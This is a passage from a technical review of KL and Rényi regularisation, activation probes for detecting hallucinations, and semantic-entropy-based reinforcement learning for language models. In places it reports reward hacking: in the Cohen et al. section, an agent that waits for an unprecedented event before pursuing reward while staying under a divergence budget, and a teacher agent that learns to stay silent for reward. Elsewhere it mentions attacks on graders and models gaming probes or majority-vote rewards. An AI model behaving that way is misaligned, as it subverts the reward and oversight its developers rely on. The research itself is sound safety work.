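Rényi divergence, D_α, approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and maximum KL divergence as α grows. At α = 2, it is 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two rows of the heavy-tailed example, so it rises instead of falling as errors become rarer. Limiting D₂ to 6.2 nats would also keep harm in the one-in-a-million example to about 2%, whereas the same limit on KL divergence allows 50%. The chi-squared penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) is closely related, since D₂ is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

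Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards, though their assumptions exclude tails as heavy as 1/t³. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the grader, higher values of α kept the grader's score closer to true quality than KL divergence did. None of these penalties would correct a falsehood that the reference model already produces, because they are all zero for a model that copies the reference.

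### Situations the reference has never seen

A reference model is usually trained to imitate human writing, but a model can be close to the imitator and still far from the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this gap can be. Suppose people never take a certain dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that matches the imitator exactly also takes the action 1% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

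Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves that weight for each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever gets the most reward. No past behaviour is evidence against it. If it takes 20 bits more to describe than the ordinary hypothesis, it has about a millionth of the weight. An agent could therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward indefinitely, while its total divergence from the imitator stays at no more than 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats.

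More training data hardly raises the safe limit on divergence, because new events that are simple to describe become scarcer very slowly.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, with Mixtral 8x7B as both the reference and the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. A budget of 10 nats produced a weaker version of this behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to the trained agents' about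 85% to 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats averages only 0.04 nats per token over the conversation. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a share of empty replies, although their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. This advice is consistent with the calculation for 500-token answers.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited a simple behaviour, silence, that the reference model was too likely to continue, but silence was harmless and the situation was not really new. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run, an agent able to find strategies with near-maximal reward, and a reward for which such strategies are bad. Current models are far from the ideal imitator and may give more or less weight to strange hypotheses than it would.

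Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the reference gives it 0, and any agent that might take the action has infinite divergence from the reference. The reference's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the plausible hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrators, an agent's divergence from the demonstrators is no greater than its divergence from this reference. The ideal version, like the Bayesian imitator, cannot be computed, and there is no established way to approximate it. Several separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where mistakes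 could be catastrophic, because all of the models might miss the same possibility.

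## Estimating the cost from activations

Anyone who runs an open model can read its activations as well as its token probabilities. If the activations indicate whether an answer is uncertain or wrong, a detector could work from a single answer instead of repeated samples.

### How a linear probe works

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it to the next layer. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits for the next token.

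A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each training example is a hidden state with a label of 1 or 0. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b to reduce the log loss on the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and b = −0.6. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the probe would output the sigmoid of 0.5, about 0.62.

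That 0.62 is an estimated chance of error if the labels record whether answers were wrong, or of high entropy if they record whether semantic entropy was high.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy:

1. Have the model write its most likely answer to a question. Save the hidden state at the last token of the question or the last token of the answer.
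2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy by counting.
3. Label the entropy high or low. The threshold is the one that minimises the squared differences between the entropies and the average of their group. For entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.50 and 2.03, it falls between 0.50 and 1.50.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state.

Sampling is needed only to train the probes, and training doesn't require knowing the right answers. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse with the hidden state from the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. A probe used at that point gives every answer to the question the same score, as semantic entropy does.

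Some of this success may come from easy cues. The biomedical dataset BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well there by recognising them. In a more convincing test, adding a passage that contained the answer to trivia questions cut Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it was trained only on prompts without passages.

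Kossen and colleagues also used the entropy probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes, which are trained on answers marked right or wrong. On familiar tasks the two performed about equally, with average AUROC differences ranging from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of entropy probes. On new tasks the entropy probes were 2.2 to 10.5 points better, and full semantic entropy did better than both. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to detect from activations than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts.

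These results come from 2024 work on models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* later tested four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that adding a correctness probe generally improved the detection of wrong answers, both by semantic entropy probes and by full semantic entropy. On trivia, the correctness probe alone scored higher than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844) but lower for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy, and the correctness probe often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones.

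Correctness probes have their largest advantage on confident errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also have scored 0.58.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) adds semantic entropy probes to a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents, and reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10%.

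### EigenScore

Some measures use activations without training a probe. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which measures how far apart several answers are inside the model. It takes the hidden state of each answer's last token, at a middle layer, as an embedding of the whole answer. For K answers, the covariances between the embeddings form a table Σ with K rows and K columns. The score is

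EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + 0.001 I) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Here det is the determinant, which equals the product of the eigenvalues λᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. Adding 0.001 I raises every eigenvalue by 0.001, so none is zero. If the answers are all alike, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to 0.001, which gives a low score. Varied answers produce more large eigenvalues and a higher score.

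The link to entropy comes from the normal distribution. If points in d dimensions follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix C, their entropy is

H = ½ log det C + (d/2)(1 + log 2π)

Greater spread therefore means a larger determinant and a higher entropy. But EigenScore is only loosely an entropy. The embeddings may not be normally distributed, and ten points can't span 4,096 dimensions, so the determinant of their full covariance matrix is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. The added 0.001 keeps EigenScore finite, but it also largely determines the score when the answers agree, so EigenScore has no natural zero, unlike semantic entropy, which is zero in that case.

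Chen and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with ten answers per question. EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on three question sets, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity was slightly better for all three models. Computing the score took 0.06 seconds, but generating the ten answers takes as much compute as it does for semantic entropy.

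EigenScore can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA 7B answered "the detroit red wings" in all ten samples, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.2 and the other nine were 0.001, for a score of −2.63 (the published scores use base-10 logarithms). Ten identical correct answers, "electors", to a question about the Holy Roman Empire also scored −2.63. Chen and colleagues tried to make such errors less consistent by clipping extreme activations while the model generates its answers, which raised EigenScore's AUROC by about one point.

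*D-Score* (2026) looks for signs of unsupported claims in the path that the hidden states take during a single pass through the model. It uses neither repeated sampling nor a trained classifier.

### Probes for invented names and dates

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

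Open models wrote detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates, citations and similar details, searched the web and marked each as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Unsupported and unverifiable details both counted as hallucinations, so a true but obscure date could get the same label as an invented one. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

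The training set had about 25,000 answers. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version of the probe uses LoRA, a method that adds small trainable changes to the language model's own weights. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
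|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the same grader labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score higher by learning the grader's mistakes. The trivia and maths tests are a better check because they have known answers, although the trivia test was easier because it excluded questions that the model got right only some of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored slightly lower than token entropy on trivia (0.92 against 0.94) and semantic entropy on maths (0.845 against 0.852).

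Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 lower. When probes trained on short answers were tested on long ones, the gap was about 0.10. The probes also worked on text by other models, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. A developer does this by running the other model's text through the probe's own model. The probe has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, so it must be using information about the claim from its own model.

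Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. In long factual answers, the best probe flagged 72% of the hallucinated details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. If 100 details in 1,000 were hallucinated, the probe would flag 72 of them correctly and 90 supported details by mistake. When the system declined to answer after a high score, it lost about half of its correct answers in order to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. The probes also don't specifically target false relationships between real things, such as a real scientist's election to a real academy in the wrong year.

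LoRA can also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty for KL divergence from the original model reduced the divergence to 0.005 nats, while the AUROC on long factual answers stayed at 0.89.

### What each score estimates

The methods differ in what they estimate as well as in what they need:

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Extra answers per question | Labels needed |
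|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty about meaning | Text | About 10 | None |
| EigenScore | Spread of the answers' embeddings | Activations | About 10 | None |
| D-Score | Signs of unsupported claims | Activations | None | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Chance of high semantic entropy | Activations | None after training | High or low entropy, computed from samples |
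| Accuracy probe | Chance of error | Activations | None | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Hallucination probe | Chance that the grader would reject a detail | Activations | None | Details checked on the web |

Even an accuracy probe can estimate error only as well as its grader marks answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders on long answers, a large language model and AlignScore, a small model that checks factual consistency. Probes were scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 is chance. When AlignScore graded the test answers, a probe trained on AlignScore's labels scored 0.39, and one trained on the language model's labels scored −0.08. The second probe did better when the language model also graded the test answers. A probe may therefore learn to predict one grader's judgements rather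 than whether answers are true.

### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 have the label. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimizing it encourages calibration on the training data, but the probe can still be miscalibrated on other data.

One reason is that errors may be rarer in use than in training. Suppose half of the training answers were wrong and the probe gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of answers are wrong in use, and nothing else has changed, the odds should be divided by nine, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31.

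Mistakes by the grader have a similar effect. If 10% of details were false and the web-searching grader made mistakes at the rates in the planted-error test, only 36% of the details it rejected would actually be false. A probe that predicted the grader's verdicts perfectly would therefore greatly overestimate how many details are false.

Calibration matters most when a system must keep its error rate below a set limit. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* chose thresholds on one set of questions and checked the error rate on another. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, entropy-based scores left the error rate far from strict targets, and adding a correctness probe brought it closer. On harder medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help.

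### Unfamiliar data

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. For short answers, the table compares the best simple probe, a small neural network that reads the middle layer, with the probability of the whole answer. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
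| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training: probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Only one of the 11 probe-based methods compared performed better than the probability of the answer on unfamiliar data, and only in one setting for one model (0.59 against 0.57). On long answers, nearly every method performed close to chance, including the probability of the answer.

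Some design choices matter much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Across both models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and 0.06. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer also worked better than using only the last token. Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on the unfamiliar data could do well, so the information was still in the activations, but its relationship to correctness had changed.

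These results are less encouraging than those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes transferred from factual text to maths. Stacey and colleagues used only 1,800 training examples per probe, but two or four times as many gave similar results, so the amount of data may not explain the difference. Their main comparison leaves out semantic entropy probes, which had transferred better than accuracy probes in 2024.

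Attention may give a more stable estimate of the cost than hidden states. A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, and their entropy measures how widely the model spreads them. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), probes on hidden states and on attention entropy both had an AUROC of 0.87 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the hidden-state probes fell to 0.62 and the attention-entropy probes to 0.74. Attention entropy also reached 0.74 without a probe.

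Another remedy is to rely on a probe only for inputs close to its training data. Stacey and colleagues built a score that relies more on the answer's probability as inputs become less familiar. It reached 0.57 to 0.64 on unfamiliar data with short answers, but did not work well with long ones.

### Reading a property and using it

A probe may predict a property from information in the activations that the model doesn't use when it writes an answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) repeats this caution from earlier research. For example, if a model makes most of its mistakes on medical questions, a probe could predict errors by recognising medical vocabulary, even if nothing in the model represents whether the answer is true.

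To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Obeso and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 which found that certain directions in the activations track whether the model knows about a person or thing and influence whether it answers or declines. A probe trained to predict errors may read different directions, so these findings may not apply to it. This matters when a probe serves as a reward, because a model could learn to change what the probe reads without making its answers more accurate.

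## Training on the model's own entropy

Semantic entropy can flag errors in a model whose weights stay fixed. A model can also be trained to lower its semantic entropy, for example with reinforcement learning, which samples answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. But subtracting semantic entropy from the reward has no effect in one of the most widely used algorithms, and versions of this penalty that do have an effect push the model towards whichever answer it already gives most often.

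### How answers compete within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of G answers.
2. Give each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
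4. Change the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

In symbols:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

update = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(sᵢ | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the model's weights, so ∇ log π(sᵢ | x) is the direction in which the probability of answer sᵢ rises fastest. The full algorithm also uses clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, and it often includes a KL penalty.

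For the ten answers about the capital of Australia, six rewards are 1 and four are 0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each Canberra answer has an advantage of 0.4/0.49 = 0.82 and each of the others −0.6/0.49 = −1.22.

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens with confident errors. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99 and "Canberra" with probability 0.01, a group of ten answers will contain no right answer about 90% of the time.

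### Why semantic entropy cancels

If a developer subtracts λ times the semantic entropy from each reward, every reward falls by 0.90λ, because the entropy is 0.90 nats for all ten answers. The average also falls by 0.90λ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages do not change, however large λ is.

The developer could instead compare rewards with a running average over other prompts. The entropy would then affect the update, but every answer in a group would still get the same push. If nine answers in a group were Canberra and one was Melbourne, the low entropy would make Melbourne more likely too. The update would be correct only on average over many groups.

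### The gradient of the entropy

A more useful reward has to differ between answers, and the derivative of the entropy shows what it should be. If pₖ is the probability of meaning k, then

∇H = −Σₖ (log pₖ + 1) ∇pₖ = −Σₖ log pₖ ∇pₖ

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. Each pₖ is the total probability of the answers with that meaning, and the derivative of an answer's probability is π(s | x) ∇ log π(s | x). Substituting this gives

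∇H = Σₛ π(s | x) × [−log p(meaning of s)] × ∇ log π(s | x)

This is an average over answers drawn from the model, and the part in square brackets is the cluster surprisal. To lower the entropy, a developer should therefore reward each answer with the negative of its cluster surprisal. Here the rewards are −0.51 for Canberra, −1.20 for Sydney and −2.30 for Melbourne. These rewards do not cancel.

Automatic differentiation of the usual estimate of semantic entropy doesn't produce this gradient. The model samples discrete tokens, and the estimate is computed from the number of sampled answers in each group. A tiny change in the weights almost always leaves those counts at 6, 3 and 1, so the derivative of the estimate is zero nearly everywhere. The formula avoids this problem by treating the surprisal as a fixed number and differentiating only log π(s | x), which is smooth.

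Token entropy is easier to handle because, for a given text, it is a smooth function of the weights, so software can differentiate it directly. But the resulting gradient omits the weights' effect on which text the model writes. The same omission occurs with KL estimates in the loss.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler reward is the share of the group that agrees with the answer, which is 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. On average, training on this reward raises the sum of the squared shares, the chance that two samples agree. The table gives the advantages under each reward.

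| Reward | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key says Canberra | 0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Answer key says Sydney | −0.65 | 1.53 | −0.65 |
| Minus semantic entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus cluster surprisal | 0.69 | −0.55 | −2.50 |
| Share of the group | 0.78 | −0.89 | −2.00 |

Only the first two rows depend on which city is the capital. Both rewards that lower entropy favour the majority answer.

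Suppose each update multiplies a meaning's probability by e raised to its share, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The multipliers in the first update are e^0.6 = 1.82, e^0.3 = 1.35 and e^0.1 = 1.11.

| Updates | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
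| 3 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.15 |

If the model had started with 0.6 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra, the same five updates would have taken Sydney to 0.97.

Training of this kind can still raise average accuracy, because majority answers are often right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 of them. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now repeats the same wrong answer every time it is asked any given one of those 40 questions. The semantic entropy of its answers to each of them is zero, so it can no longer help to detect the errors.

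### Experiments without an answer key

In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), in which the only reward for an answer is its group's share of the samples. For maths, they trained base models on 20,000 questions without reference answers, sampled seven solutions per question, and grouped the solutions by final answer. For other subjects, they took twelve samples for each of 18,000 questions and used a small language model to identify matching answers.

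The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The maths figures are averages over five benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Model and test | Untrained | Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, maths | 28.1 | Not reported | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, maths | 30.7 | Not reported | 48.1 | 46.8 |
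| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* revises the 7B maths result to a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.

EMPO did about as well on maths as training with an answer key did, and somewhat worse on MMLU-Pro. But much of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the 3B model's score by more than EMPO did and gave the 7B model about four-fifths of EMPO's gain.

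Zhang, Wu and colleagues think the training makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. When they allowed many attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, the untrained model caught up with the trained ones and sometimes overtook them. This would be expected if training concentrates probability on answers the model already gave often.

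They also warn that a model could exploit the reward by settling on a frequent wrong answer. To prevent this, they train only on questions whose semantic entropy is neither very high nor very low. This may slow the drift towards overconfidence, but it can't identify the questions where the most common answer is wrong. The entropy is 0.90 nats whether the six answers are Canberra or Sydney, so the filter keeps both questions or drops both.

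Lowering token entropy gives similar results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods. The first uses gradient descent to lower token entropy on text the model wrote. The second uses negative entropy as the only reward. The third lowers entropy while the model is answering, without changing its weights. They report that, with a 7B Qwen model, the second method matched or beat GRPO and another algorithm, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

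Minimizing entropy may improve a model's reasoning with very little training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains in maths, logic and coding from a single unlabelled question and about ten updates. Ten updates on one question are unlikely to teach a model much mathematics, so the method probably changes how the model uses what it already learned. The paper also reports that training amplifies tokens that were already likely.

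Lower entropy itself may not cause all of these gains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across several model families, but the largest came from Qwen2.5-Math models that scored near zero before training because they followed instructions poorly. Raising entropy can also help this kind of model. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier experiment in which a term that encouraged entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B by 27.4% on the MATH500 benchmark. If raising and lowering entropy both help, some of the benefit may come from a side effect such as better formatting.

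All of these results are from reasoning tasks. EMPO's evaluation reports accuracy but not whether the model became more confident in its remaining errors, which is the main danger of rewarding the majority answer.

### Semantic entropy as a weight on updates

Some methods keep the answer key and use semantic entropy only to decide how much to learn from each question. In SEED-GRPO, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiply each advantage by a factor that shrinks as entropy rises:

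new advantage = A × f(α × SE / SE_max)

Here SE is the semantic entropy of the group, SE_max is log G and α sets the strength of the effect. The factor is never negative, so it can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. If most answers in the group are Sydney but the answer key has Canberra, training still makes Sydney less likely, but more slowly. The entropy doesn't cancel here because it multiplies the advantages after the group comparison.

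Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 56.6% accuracy on five maths benchmarks when trained with SEED-GRPO and 51.4% with the baseline, a variant of GRPO. The 56.6% was SEED-GRPO's best result, and its average over three runs was 54.7%. The 56.6% also came after 928 updates, compared with 400 for the baseline. At 384 updates, SEED-GRPO scored 81.4% on the MATH benchmark against the baseline's 80.0%, and 40.0% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 against 43.3%, a difference of one question. With 16 samples per question instead of 8, SEED-GRPO averaged 58.2% after only 360 updates, but there is no baseline with 16 samples to compare it with.

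It is also unclear how strongly the method weakens the updates. The main runs used a linear f with α = 0.02. If f is one minus its argument, the largest possible entropy would shrink an update by only 2%, which could hardly explain a gain of several points. But the paper's formula for estimating entropy uses the raw probabilities of whole solutions, which could give values far above the stated maximum.

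Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* that learning less from uncertain questions discards useful information. When answers are graded against a key, the model learns most from groups of sampled answers that include both right and wrong ones, and these groups tend to have high entropy. Entropy also doesn't show whether disagreement is useful. Ten answers split 6–3–1 have the same entropy whether the six matching answers are right or all ten are wrong, but in the second case all the advantages are zero. The paper proposes weighting updates by how much the rewards vary and how far apart the answers are in meaning, and reports better results than entropy-based weights on question answering and maths.

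Semantic entropy can also set the order of the training questions. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each maths question before training and started with the questions that had the lowest semantic entropy. They also applied a KL penalty only at tokens where the model's entropy was low, to stop that entropy from falling further. The rewards still come from an answer key, so the method doesn't use entropy to judge whether answers are true.

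Training raised a 1.5B model's average single-answer accuracy across six benchmarks from 37.8% to 44.0%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary GRPO. The chance that at least one of several attempts was right was 68.6%, compared with 61.6% for GRPO. With a 7B model, gains were large on AIME, but single-answer accuracy on MATH500 was slightly lower than with GRPO (73.8% against 74.8%).

### A method that measures hallucination

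Of the methods in this group, only DEEPO was tested directly for hallucination. *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images and videos, and tested it on three hallucination benchmarks. One of them, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture. Higher scores are better.

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | HallusionBench |
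|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 52.2 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 |
| DEEPO | 85.8 | 57.6 | 69.7 |

DEEPO addresses two weaknesses of GRPO. The first is that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. This happened in 12% of groups for the tenth of questions with the lowest semantic entropy, and in 63% for the tenth with the highest. When entropy is high, DEEPO gives the model a hint, which is the start of a worked solution without the final answer, to continue from. Of the questions that received a hint and had started with no right answers, 60% then got at least one. A right answer raises the group's average reward, so the wrong ones get negative advantages.

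The second weakness is that confident tokens are hard to change. For a token drawn from probabilities pᵢ, the average squared size of the gradient with respect to the logits is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

This quantity is 0.5 when two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. In answers with negative advantages, DEEPO adds 0.05 to it and uses the reciprocal as the token's weight, so confident tokens get more weight. Before rescaling, the weight is 1.8 in the first case and 14.3 in the second. In answers with positive advantages, DEEPO gives confident tokens less weight so that they don't become even more certain.

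Entropy accounts for only part of the improvement. Giving out the same proportion of hints at random lowered the POPE score from 85.8 to 85.1 and the HallusionBench score from 69.7 to 69.3, both still above GRPO. Training on the worked solutions first and then using GRPO gave 85.0 and 69.4, and neither score differed from DEEPO's by more than chance could explain.

DEEPO also does not solve the problem of confident errors. If the model repeats one wrong answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, so no hint appears. The advantages are also zero, so increasing their weight has no effect. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it applies to every method that rewards only final outcomes.

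### Why reasoning research tries to keep entropy up

An entropy penalty also conflicts with the common aim in reasoning research of keeping entropy from falling. A model can learn from a right answer only if it sometimes produces one, and a model that has become nearly certain rarely samples alternatives.

Entropy falls quickly without any penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this using eleven open models, three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, token entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance, as a summary of the study reports. The results fit the formula

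R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are positive constants. Once H reaches zero, R can't rise above b − a.

In this formula, lower entropy goes with better performance, but the rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, and entropy fell as a side effect. Forcing entropy to zero by other means, such as an entropy penalty, wouldn't necessarily bring the same gain.

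Entropy falls when updates raise the logits of tokens that are already likely. Cui and colleagues found that a small share of tokens causes most of the fall. To restrain these tokens, they proposed Clip-Cov, which blocks some of their updates, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to them. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, gives average scores for a 32B Qwen model of 45.8 with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

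Other methods aim for a minimum level of entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests one that adjusts a bonus to keep entropy above a threshold, such as its value before training. A fixed bonus is riskier. Cao and colleagues found that it could make entropy rise out of control. Clipping, which limits changes in probability, also affects entropy. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raises entropy, and removing the lower limit reduces it.

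An entropy penalty can even stop a model from learning the truth when the answer key is perfect. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and one wrong answer otherwise, and training maximises p − λH. The slope of this objective is

1 − λ log[(1 − p)/p]

At p = 0.01 the logarithm is 4.6, so the slope is negative for any λ above 0.22, and training makes the right answer even less likely. The model has to pass through p = 0.5, where entropy is highest, to move from a confident error to a confident correct answer. An entropy penalty makes this harder, most of all for the errors that are already hardest to detect.

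Keeping entropy high isn't a reliable goal either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) trained 3B and 7B Qwen models with six methods and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH500. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3B, but at 7B its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Each method was run only once per model size, so the rankings could partly reflect chance.

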